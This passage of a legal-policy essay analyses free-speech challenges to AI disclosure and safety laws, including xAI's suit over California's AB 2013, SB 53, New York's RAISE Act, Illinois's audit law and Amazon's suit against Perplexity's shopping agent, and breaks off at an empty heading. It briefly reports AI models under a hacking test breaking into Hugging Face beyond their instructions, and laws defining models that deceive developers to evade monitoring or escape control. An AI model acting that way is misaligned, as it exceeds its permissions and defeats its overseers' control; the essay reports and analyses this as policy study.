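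Judge Milan Smith had pressed this point at an appeal hearing, suggesting that nobody can decide whether something is harmful to children without judging its content, according to Tech Policy Press' *Constitutionality of California Child Online Safety Law Disputed in Court of Appeals*. The state's lawyer answered that the law was about how companies use data. The requirement failed because it made companies judge other people's speech and then act on that judgment, even though the reports would have gone to the attorney general on request and stayed confidential.

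The litigation over that act continued in 2025, when the US District Court for the Northern District of California issued its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Second Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025). The Ninth Circuit heard the state's appeal in January 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *SCOTUS Precedent Shades California's Internet Safety Injunction* (2026).

### What AB 2013 requires

Since 1 January 2026, a developer that offers Californians a generative AI system, free or paid, must post a "high-level summary" of its training datasets on its website. The statute lists twelve topics, which The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* reprints along with long extracts from the court's ruling. The developer must state:

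- who supplied or owns the datasets, whether the developer bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted, trademarked or patented material;
- roughly how many data points they contain, of what types, and how they serve the system's purpose;
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information;
- how and why the developer cleaned or modified them;
- when the developer collected the data and first used it, and whether the system relies on synthetic data, meaning data that a computer generated.

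The law covers systems released since the start of 2022 and has no general exemption for small companies or open-weight models, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The law exempts systems used only for security, flying aircraft, or national defence. It sets no penalty of its own, and California would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, under which the nonprofits sued to stop frontier development.

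AB 2013 is mainly a consumer law, but its supporters also make a safety argument for it. CAIDP, an advocacy group that backs the law, argues in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that removing certain material from training data is probably the best safeguard against models helping with chemical or biological weapons. The group points out that without disclosure, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has removed it. They might not be able to tell even with disclosure, because a developer could answer the question about data cleaning with one sentence about removing harmful content, and readers could not check how thorough the removal was.

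### xAI's claims

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025. The next day it posted a limited summary that, by its own account, revealed no trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries and did not sue. xAI has since challenged other states' AI laws as well, including Colorado's, as Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes, and a Minnesota ban on tools that undress people in pictures (AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*).

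xAI's main free-speech claim is that the law compels it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok, and must therefore satisfy strict scrutiny. The company also argues that the exemptions make the law content-based. Sokhansanj (2026) considers this second argument weak in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, and he seems to be right, since exempting aircraft software favours no opinion.

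xAI also accused the state of viewpoint discrimination. It pointed to a passage in the legislative record about data "riddled with implicit and explicit biases" and argued that California wanted to influence what models say by exposing what goes into them. If a court accepted this, the law would almost certainly fall. A state that made newspapers list their sources in order to shame them into changing their politics would have the same problem.

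The trade-secret claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which bars the government from taking private property without compensation. xAI says its datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". Sokhansanj observes that the claim could be stronger because the law reaches back to 2022, and developers of older models had no warning that they would have to disclose anything. But the claim can succeed only if a "high-level summary" has to reveal a trade secret, and two of xAI's competitors evidently think it doesn't. xAI also argued that the statute is too vague to obey, partly because it does not define "dataset".

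### The ruling of 4 March 2026

Judge Jesus Bernal, of the federal trial court for the Los Angeles area, refused to suspend the law while the case continues. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that xAI won only on standing, its right to bring the suit. California had declined to promise not to enforce the law against the company.

Bernal started from strict scrutiny, the First Amendment standard xAI wanted. Under a 2025 Ninth Circuit decision, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*, that standard normally applies to a law that makes a company communicate directly with the public, unless the speech is commercial. Bernal thought a training-data summary was probably commercial speech, even though it is not an advertisement, because it gives people information about a product they might buy or use. His example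 was a customer who wants to know whether a model was trained on certain medical data.

The judge rejected xAI's viewpoint-discrimination claim because the phrase about biases came from the California Labor Federation, a supporter of the bill, not from the statute or any legislator. The statute does not require a developer to report on bias or change its model.

Bernal then had to choose between the two tests for commercial speech. He wrote that he "might be inclined" to find the disclosures factual and uncontroversial, which would normally lead to *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has seldom used that test outside misleading advertising, so he applied *Central Hudson*. This cautious choice put California at some disadvantage, because *Central Hudson* lets a court ask whether the state demanded more disclosure than it needed.

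Even so, Bernal concluded that xAI had shown "a distinct possibility" of winning its First Amendment claim, but not the likelihood that a preliminary injunction requires. He thought it "strains credulity" that no consumer could learn anything useful from a dataset summary. But he added that evidence might later show that such summaries are of little use for important decisions, or that the law goes further than necessary.

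The other claims failed mostly for lack of detail. xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or much larger than its competitors', or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes Judge Bernal's criticism of "generalizations and hypotheticals". On xAI's vagueness claim, Bernal remarked that the company had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

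### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom" in a brief quoted by Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. California replied in July that the disclosures are "classic commercial speech" (MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026)). The state now wants a more lenient test than the one Bernal used. The Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, supports it on that point. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) argues for relaxed review of laws that promote accurate information about commercial products.

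The judges heard argument on 18 November 2026. According to Popular AI, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. This is hard for the state to answer because the twelve topics are only a minimum, and the statute does not specify how much detail a "high-level summary" needs. The court had not published a decision as of 28 November. Bernal had paused the proceedings in his court, and developers still had to comply with the law.

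The Ninth Circuit could affirm because xAI offered too little evidence, without deciding which test applies. If it adopts *Central Hudson*, states can keep their disclosure laws but will need evidence that each one works. According to Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws*, a ruling that strict scrutiny applies would threaten nearly every disclosure law, including the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Ben Rashkovich, a lawyer whose organization filed a brief supporting California, told Transformer that he expects the courts to lean toward the state.

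### What makes a disclosure duty easier to defend

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts rather than judgments. A company can state as fact whether a dataset contains personal information, but whether the dataset is "biased" depends on a definition, and a company that has to use the state's definition is in much the same position as X Corp. The same distinction applies to safety testing. A developer can report its model's score on a test of hacking ability without endorsing a theory of AI risk, but it can't explain how the model threatens society without giving an opinion.

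A disclosure law is also easier to defend when it is connected to a sale. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* reports that the bill's author, Jacqui Irwin, had said the summaries would let consumers "compare competing systems and services". This matches the reasoning that Bernal accepted. Safety disclosures fit that reasoning less well, because the people who would die in an engineered epidemic are mostly not the developer's customers. A state can answer that a hospital choosing a model cares whether it is safe, but that answer doesn't apply to a model the developer uses only internally, since nobody is being asked to buy it.

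Letting developers redact trade secrets mainly protects a disclosure law against the trade-secret claim. California's SB 53 expressly allows such redactions, while AB 2013 has no such clause. Redaction should also help under *Central Hudson*, because the law then compels less disclosure. It would not have saved the law in *X Corp.*, where the company objected to taking a position on the state's categories.

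California's defence also depends on readers being able to use the information. Demanding less detail weakens xAI's trade-secret claim, but makes it harder to show that the summaries help anyone. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's summary groups the data for all its systems into broad sources such as public material, partnerships, users and synthetic data. xAI's summary uses similarly broad categories. Someone deciding between ChatGPT and Grok would learn little from comparing the two summaries.

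More specific disclosure questions might help. A group of AI researchers told the Ninth Circuit that undisclosed training data can conceal "benchmark contamination" (MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026)). A model's benchmark is contaminated when the model has trained on the questions later used to test it, which inflates its score. A buyer comparing scores would want to know about this, and a developer could disclose it without revealing much about the rest of its data. None of AB 2013's twelve topics directly covers contamination.

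## Safety reports, incident notices and whistleblower protection under SB 53 and similar laws

On 29 September 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Like the training-data law that xAI is challenging, it requires AI companies to disclose information. But SB 53 deals with catastrophic risks, and companies send some of the information to a state office in confidence instead of publishing it. Some of the law's provisions would be much harder to challenge than others.

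### Who has to comply

GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the statute, which applies to "frontier developers". These are companies or people who have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computational operations, counting later fine-tuning. The heavier duties and the civil penalties apply only to "large" developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The penalties are at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for them.

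A computing threshold usually helps a state distinguish its law from Minnesota's ink tax, but SB 53's threshold helps less than it could because the act covers only models "designed for generality of output". An equally large model that only designed proteins would probably be exempt, so a developer could argue that the law singles out models that write and talk. The revenue threshold strengthens this argument, because the Supreme Court objected to the ink tax partly because an exemption left only a few large newspapers paying it. California can respond that general models can do the widest range of damage and that rich companies can best afford the paperwork.

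Most of the duties concern "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

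No court has ruled on any of SB 53's provisions. The list below ranks them roughly from least to most exposed to a free-speech challenge, based on cases about other laws.

| Provision | What the company has to do | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblower protection | Not silence or punish certain employees | Very low |
| Incident reports | Tell the state about an event, in confidence | Low |
| Compliance with its own safety framework | Do what it has said it will do | Low |
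| Basic facts about a new model | Publish its release date, languages, intended uses and so on | Low to moderate |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Give the state its own assessments, in confidence | Moderate |
| Ban on false statements | Not mislead anyone about catastrophic risk | Moderate |
| Safety framework | Publish how it approaches catastrophic risk | Moderate to high |
| Results of risk assessments | Publish how dangerous it found its model to be | Highest |

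### Confidential reports to the state

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition covers theft of or tampering with model weights that results in death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office will publish an annual summary without company names.

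Businesses file similar reports about workplace accidents and the side effects of drugs. In *Full Value Advisors v. SEC* (2011), an investment manager objected on free-speech grounds to telling the Securities and Exchange Commission which shares it held. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., disagreed, partly because the commission was the only audience. An incident report to an emergency office is similar because it also goes to a government agency rather than the public.

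Reporting requirements can be challenged even when the reports are confidential. In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's requirement that charities confidentially disclose their major donors to the attorney general. The Court was protecting people's freedom to support causes without exposure, and the state had a record of leaking the forms. The Ninth Circuit also blocked a requirement for confidential reports about online risks to children, because companies had to judge which content was harmful. An incident report raises neither problem, since it describes an event and names no political supporters.

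Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are more open to a First Amendment challenge because they contain judgments. But a company reports only its own judgments about its own product, and only from assessments it has already made. Legislators originally planned to make companies publish this material. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lists the move to confidential summaries among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns.

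President Biden's executive order of October 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require companies to report planned and ongoing training runs, how they protected the weights, and the results of safety tests. It used the same threshold of 10^26 operations, with a lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Operators of large computing clusters had to report their location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* now lists it as defunct.

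The 2023 order was less exposed to a First Amendment challenge than much of SB 53, because companies reported to the government and published nothing. Its critics mostly argued that the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about supplying the military, did not authorize the reports. The order was also more useful in one respect, because it gave officials notice of a powerful model before training finished, which SB 53 does not do. A duty to report that a training run has started, how large it is and who holds the weights would be easy to defend, because companies would be reporting facts to an agency.

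SB 53 defines an incident narrowly, for reasons other than the First Amendment. The committee's analysis says that, to address opposition, legislators limited several categories to incidents that actually cause harm. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face in July 2026 during a test of their hacking ability. KQED wrote that the models "were told to hack", but that nobody had told them to break into another company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing.

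Pho (2026) writes in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the break-in fell outside SB 53. It injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. The clause about models that deceive their developers might cover a future escape, but a state would have to show both the deception and the increased risk.

In August, OpenAI asked California to "expand safeguards" in the law (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The company had opposed the law before it passed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The legislature could add break-ins that cause no harm to the list of reportable incidents with little free-speech risk, since the developer would still be describing an event to an agency.

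### Published frameworks and risk assessments

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it approaches ten subjects. These include the capability thresholds it uses to identify dangerous models, the precautions it takes when a model crosses them, its use of outside evaluators, its security for unreleased weights, and the risk that a model will get around human oversight during internal use. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, along with the reasons for it, within 30 days.

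In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without following its own safety framework. OpenAI disputed the accusation. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that SB 53's requirements are to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. A claim that a company skipped a precaution it had promised resembles an ordinary consumer-protection claim.

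The duty to publish the framework is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge than the duty to follow it. A challenger could rely on *X Corp. v. Bonta*, in which the Ninth Circuit blocked a requirement that social media companies report their positions on categories the state had chosen. SB 53 also chooses the categories. A developer that thinks AI escaping human control is science fiction must still publish how it manages that risk. It might be able to comply by writing that it considers the risk negligible and takes no special measures, but that statement would reveal its opinion on a disputed question.

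California has good grounds for distinguishing *X Corp.*, where the reports were about how companies treat other people's political speech. A framework is about the hazards of a company's own product, and the state does not prescribe how the company should address them. The Assembly committee stressed that the bill sets no particular standards and asks developers only to explain "whether and how" they deal with catastrophic risks. Large companies were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, which makes it harder for them to call the duty a serious intrusion.

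When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. Every frontier developer must include basic facts, such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses, and a way to contact the company. These facts are at least as neutral as those required by California's training-data law, and they are obviously useful to customers.

Large developers must also publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, and the extent to which outsiders took part. This duty is the act's most open to legal challenge, because a conclusion about whether a model poses a catastrophic risk is an opinion, unlike a test score. Sokhansanj and Arnold suspect that judges are more cautious about disclosures that make a product look harmful than about those that tell users how it works. A published finding that a model could help someone build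 a weapon makes the model look harmful.

California would probably reply that the company chooses the test, the threshold and the wording, so it never has to repeat the government's view. That makes the duty milder than a compulsory warning label. It also helps the state that the company publishes the report when it offers its model to customers, which connects the report to a sale. If a court still applied strict scrutiny, California could argue that preventing mass deaths is a compelling interest. It would have more trouble showing that the public needs to read the summaries, rather than just a state office.

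As a reason for publication, the Assembly committee's analysis repeats a comparison to tobacco companies, which concealed their knowledge that smoking caused lung cancer. The comparison came from an expert group convened by Newsom. Outside scientists can check a published claim, while a confidential one reaches only officials, who may lack the expertise to check it. This argument is serious, but the tobacco comparison fits test results better than a company's overall opinion about risk.

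Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or public safety, as long as they describe and justify the redaction and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 has a severability clause, so if a court struck down the requirement to publish risk assessments, the incident-reporting and whistleblower rules would remain in force.

### The ban on false statements

SB 53 forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

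States have always punished fraud, but not every lie is fraud, and in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) the Supreme Court rejected the idea that falsehood alone puts speech outside the First Amendment. The Court struck down a federal law against falsely claiming to have won military medals. SB 53 goes further than ordinary fraud law because it requires a false statement to be material but does not require that anyone relied on it or lost anything. SB 53 also isn't limited to advertising, so a chief executive's remark in a podcast could count.

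The ban on false statements is easiest to defend when it is applied to statements about what a company did. If a developer announces that it tested whether a model would help make nerve agents but never ran the test, the state can treat the announcement much like a false safety claim about a car. A penalty for saying "our models pose no catastrophic risk" would be harder to defend because that is a prediction, but the good-faith exemption covers most such statements. The ban applies to exaggerated dangers as well as false reassurance, so it would be difficult to attack as favouring one side of the debate.

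### New York's rules and Illinois's audits

New York's amended RAISE Act uses California's $500 million revenue threshold for large developers. Maximum penalties are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the Morrison Foerster alert on the amendments. Developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. The shorter deadline takes more effort to meet but does not change what a company must report.

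The more important difference is that New York gave a regulator the power to write further rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls its authority broad. The act's exposure will therefore depend partly on rules to come. A standard form for incident reports would be unremarkable. If the office instead told companies to publish their views on a list of risks it had drawn up, it would bring the act closer to the law in *X Corp.*

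Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The act largely follows the California model and, like the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. From 1 January 2028, large developers must also hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they comply with the act. An earlier version of California's bill required audits from 2030, but the legislature removed that requirement before passing the bill.

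Hiring an auditor and giving it access to company records are conduct, and publicly listed companies have to do both for their accounts. Illinois also sets requirements for publishing the results, according to BillTrack50's summary. Those requirements compel speech, and a company may have to publish criticism of itself. They are easier to defend if the auditor answers a factual question, such as whether the company ran the tests its framework promised. If the auditor had to judge whether a model is acceptably safe, the company would be publishing someone else's opinion on a disputed subject. A legislature worried about this could have the auditor report only to the attorney general.

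### Whistleblower protection

Most safety laws make a company say something or stop doing something, whereas whistleblower protection lets its employees speak when a contract or the fear of dismissal would otherwise keep them quiet. It neither compels nor restricts the company's own speech. In June 2024, a group consisting mostly of current and former OpenAI employees complained in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring the problem. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee cited the letter in its analysis of SB 1047.

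SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make or enforce a contract or policy that stops a covered employee from reporting a danger, and forbids it to retaliate against one who does. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has violated SB 53. The law protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate. It does not protect reports to a newspaper, which a confidentiality agreement can still forbid.

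Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give each person who makes a report a monthly update on what the company has done about it. An employee who sues over being fired, for example, must show that her report contributed to the decision. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired her anyway.

The main weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protection is that it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who builds training software and notices a danger is probably not covered, and the legislature removed contractors from the bill. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. Other workers can use California's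 general whistleblower law, but it protects reports of illegal acts, and much of what might make a frontier model dangerous is legal. Illinois has added stronger duties on internal reporting, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

When California's whistleblower protections make a promise of confidentiality unenforceable, they remove a restriction on speech. Companies can object that these protections override private contracts and put trade secrets at risk, but the objection fails as a free-speech argument. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the Supreme Court held that a state may enforce a promise of confidentiality against a newspaper. It did not require states to enforce every such promise.

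The objection is stronger under other parts of the Constitution. The Contracts Clause limits state laws that impair existing agreements, and SB 53 applies to agreements that employees signed before it passed. But courts usually accept such laws if they serve a significant public purpose by reasonable means, and SB 53 overrides an agreement only for reports to a few recipients on a few subjects. A 2016 federal law already gives employees immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official to report a suspected violation of law. SB 53 goes slightly further by also protecting reports of dangers that break no law. The reports are exempt from public-records requests, and officials must strongly consider trade secrets before passing the reports on.

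One small part of the whistleblower chapter compels speech, because developers must tell covered employees about their rights, for example by posting a notice in the workplace. In 2013 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down a federal rule that made employers display a poster about union rights. The court later abandoned part of its reasoning, and SB 53 lets companies send the notice to individual employees instead of posting it. Even if a court struck down the notice requirement, the ban on retaliation would remain.

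In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill that would go further, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, with a companion bill in the House. It would protect employees and contractors throughout the AI industry, including those who report security weaknesses that could let someone steal a model. Companies could not make workers waive this protection. The bill does not appear to have become law by early December 2026.

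### The December 2025 order and the lack of lawsuits

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), raised the possibility that state reporting laws violate the First Amendment. It told the Commerce Department to publish a list of "onerous" state AI laws within 90 days. The list had to include laws that "may compel AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information" in a way that would violate the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The order also created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states with laws on the list.

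The order names only one state law, Colorado's act on algorithmic discrimination, and does not explain which reporting duties would be unconstitutional or why. An executive order also cannot strike down a state law. The order tells the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would displace conflicting state laws. The administration therefore does not seem to think every disclosure duty violates the First Amendment, since a federal one would have to pass the same tests.

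The Justice Department set up its task force on 9 January 2026. In February two members of Congress urged the Commerce Department to include New York's RAISE Act in its evaluation, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. Washington Legal Foundation (2026) reported in June that the Commerce Department still had not published its list of state laws, due in March, and that the delay was also holding up the Federal Communications Commission.

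Nobody appears to have sued over California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act or Illinois's SB 315 by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws are not yet in force, so challenges to them may still come. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, but Anthropic supported the bill, OpenAI now wants the law strengthened, and a company that sued would have to explain to its customers why it didn't want to discuss catastrophic risk. A developer facing a penalty would have a stronger reason to fight the law, and it could raise the First Amendment as a defence.

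Congress could also displace the state laws before any court rules on them. In June 2026 a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a draft bill that would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". If it passed, a developer objecting to publishing its views on catastrophic risk could bring the same compelled-speech claim against the federal government.

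## Amazon's suit against Perplexity and rules for what AI agents do

SB 53 requires large developers to plan for the risk that a model carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. AI agents can also cause disputes through ordinary tasks such as shopping. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site for its users. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit's ruling in the case was the first by a federal appeals court on how federal law applies to such agents.

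### The dispute over Comet

Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an optional agent called the Assistant. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that its AI products were not allowed to use Amazon's store. Perplexity declined to use a "user-agent string", a line of text that identifies software to a website, which would have let Amazon block the Assistant. Amazon alleges that when it put up a barrier anyway, Perplexity released an update within 24 hours to get around it, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*.

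Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California statute. The CFAA makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorization, and it also lets some victims sue. Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. Engadget's *Amazon wins a temporary injunction against Perplexity's Comet browser* reports that she found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts with their permission "but without authorization by Amazon". She ordered Perplexity to stay out of password-protected areas and destroy its copies of Amazon's data. The Ninth Circuit paused the order before it took effect.

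On 4 August the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction, mainly because of how Comet works. The Assistant sends screenshots of the browser window to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the browser, running on the user's computer, communicates with Amazon. The CFAA applies to "whoever" gains access, and the court called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). The court concluded that the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of AI browsers to criminal liability.

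At the June hearing, Judge Eric Tung had offered another view, that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity" and the company then goes in, according to a report on Stockopedia. That description would better fit an agent that ran on its developer's servers and contacted websites from there. Ropes & Gray warns developers that a court might treat such a design differently.

The judges said they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left tort claims open and noted that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

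*Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. Contract law may serve Amazon better than the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LinkedIn failed to stop the company hiQ from collecting public profiles under that act, but later obtained $500,000 and a permanent injunction after a judge found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement. No ruling on the amended complaint was known by early December 2026.

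### Free speech in the case

Perplexity does not appear to have raised a First Amendment defence. Its appeal brief argued that Amazon had misread the computer-crime laws and that Chesney had merged the separate tests for an injunction, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). The Ninth Circuit based its decision on the statutes and did not rule on free speech.

Outside groups cited speech as a reason to read the CFAA narrowly. The ACLU and the Knight First Amendment Institute argued in *Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union* (2026) that Amazon's theory would discourage journalists and researchers from using automated tools, because a company that disliked an investigation could withdraw permission by letter and then threaten a hacking claim. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) gives an example involving Amazon. ProPublica reporters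 wrote a program that posed as a customer without Prime and collected product listings, and they found that Amazon's ranking hid the best deals from many shoppers.

A First Amendment defence of the Assistant's shopping would probably have failed, because buying printer paper expresses nothing. ProPublica's program has a better claim to protection, because the reporters were gathering facts to publish. In 2018 a federal trial court compared automated data collection to using a tape recorder instead of taking written notes. But even reporters must usually obey laws that apply to everyone. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media*, the First Amendment did not protect a newspaper that broke a promise of confidentiality.

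### From prompt to executed command

A developer could argue that any law about an agent's acts restricts speech, because an agent acts by generating text. But human hackers also work by typing, and laws against hacking still apply to them. Under *Giboney*, the case about the ice peddlers, a state can punish a course of conduct that people carry out partly through language. In *Corley*, the court held that the First Amendment covers computer code but upheld a law aimed at what the code makes a computer do.

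The ACLU brief describes an agent as a language model that turns a user's request into commands, combined with code that runs them. For example, the manager of a medical clinic might ask an agent to free up space on the clinic's computer.

1. **The prompt.** The manager types "Delete whatever we don't need." A law against typing this would restrict a person's words. A court could still use the prompt later as evidence of what she intended.
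2. **The generated command.** The model writes a line of text that, if a computer runs it, will delete a folder of patient records. A rule here would restrict the model's output, and it could also stop the model from showing a student how to delete a folder.
3. **The check.** The software around the model recognizes the line as a command and either runs it or holds it back. A law could require this software to confirm that the manager has authority over the records, ask her to approve the deletion, and log her answer.
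4. **The executed command.** The computer deletes the records. Negligence law and rules on keeping medical records apply just as they would if an employee had dragged the folder to the trash.
5. **The report.** The model tells the manager that it has freed 40 gigabytes. A duty to mention which files it deleted would compel speech, but the information is factual and goes to a customer about a product she is using.

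A rule about checking or executing the command is the least open to a free-speech challenge, because the model can still write about deleting files and the manager can still read what it writes. The same is true of rules about logging in, paying a bill or breaking into a network. It would not matter if the model also explained why it was deleting the records, since the clinic would lose them anyway.

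### When the act is itself a message

A state can regulate how an AI agent gets into someone's email account, even if the agent uses the account to draft and send messages. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used Facebook members' data, with their consent, to send messages promoting its own site. The Ninth Circuit held the company liable under the CFAA, regardless of the messages' content, because it kept accessing Facebook's computers after Facebook told it to stop.

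A requirement that a person approve every email before an agent sends it would burden speech directly. Because it would apply regardless of content, it would probably face intermediate scrutiny. The state could defend the requirement more easily for bulk messages to strangers, where it can cite fraud and spam, than for a note to a neighbour. If the law required approval only for emails about elections, it would be content-based and much harder to defend.

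Agents that post opinions are an even harder case. The ACLU brief describes two experiments, one in which researchers' Twitter bots showed people opposing political views and one in which a bot posted reminders about community norms in Reddit discussions. A ban on posting by agents would have stopped both, and it would also stop a user who can't type from having an agent publish her views. The researchers and the user chose to communicate, so they have free-speech claims of their own, even if a court decides that a model's output is not speech when nobody chose the message.

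A disclosure rule would restrict less. Since 2019 California has prohibited people from using a bot to deceive someone about its artificial identity in order to sell something or influence a vote. A requirement to label every post an agent makes would compel more speech than that law does, and users could cite the Supreme Court's protection of anonymous leaflets in *McIntyre*. The comparison is imperfect, because labeling a post as made by software does not reveal who is behind it.

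Publishing code raises the same dispute as the printable-gun files. If a researcher tells an agent to post attack code alongside an article, a court would have to ask whether the code is expressive, as it would if she had posted it herself. But if the agent runs the code against a hospital, it is breaking into the hospital's computers. And if the agent uploads an employer's secret code from an account it had no permission to use, the state can punish the misuse of the account without deciding whether code is speech.

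### Restricting a model because of what agents might do

A legislature might require developers to make their models refuse to write code that exploits software flaws, because an agent could run it. That reason concerns conduct, but the rule would suppress text, including text that only a person would read. After *Chiles*, the state could not avoid First Amendment review by pointing to the many cases in which an agent would have run the code. A security teacher challenging the rule could argue that the state should have regulated the running of such code instead.

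The state can reasonably reply that someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it with software that has no checks, and that anyone can copy code out of a chatbot and run it by hand. A hospital's systems may already be down by the time the police find the attacker. A court might accept this argument under intermediate scrutiny if the rule covered only working attack code for serious flaws. Under strict scrutiny, the state would have to show why it could not rely on narrower measures.

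One narrower rule would apply only when a model's output goes to a tool. The developer would have to train the agent not to issue destructive commands without authorization, but the model could still explain those commands to a person who asked. This follows the distinction in *Corley* between what code tells people and what it makes a computer do. The rule would not stop a person from copying the code, but hacking laws already apply to anyone who uses it to break into a computer.

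### Identity, permission and approval

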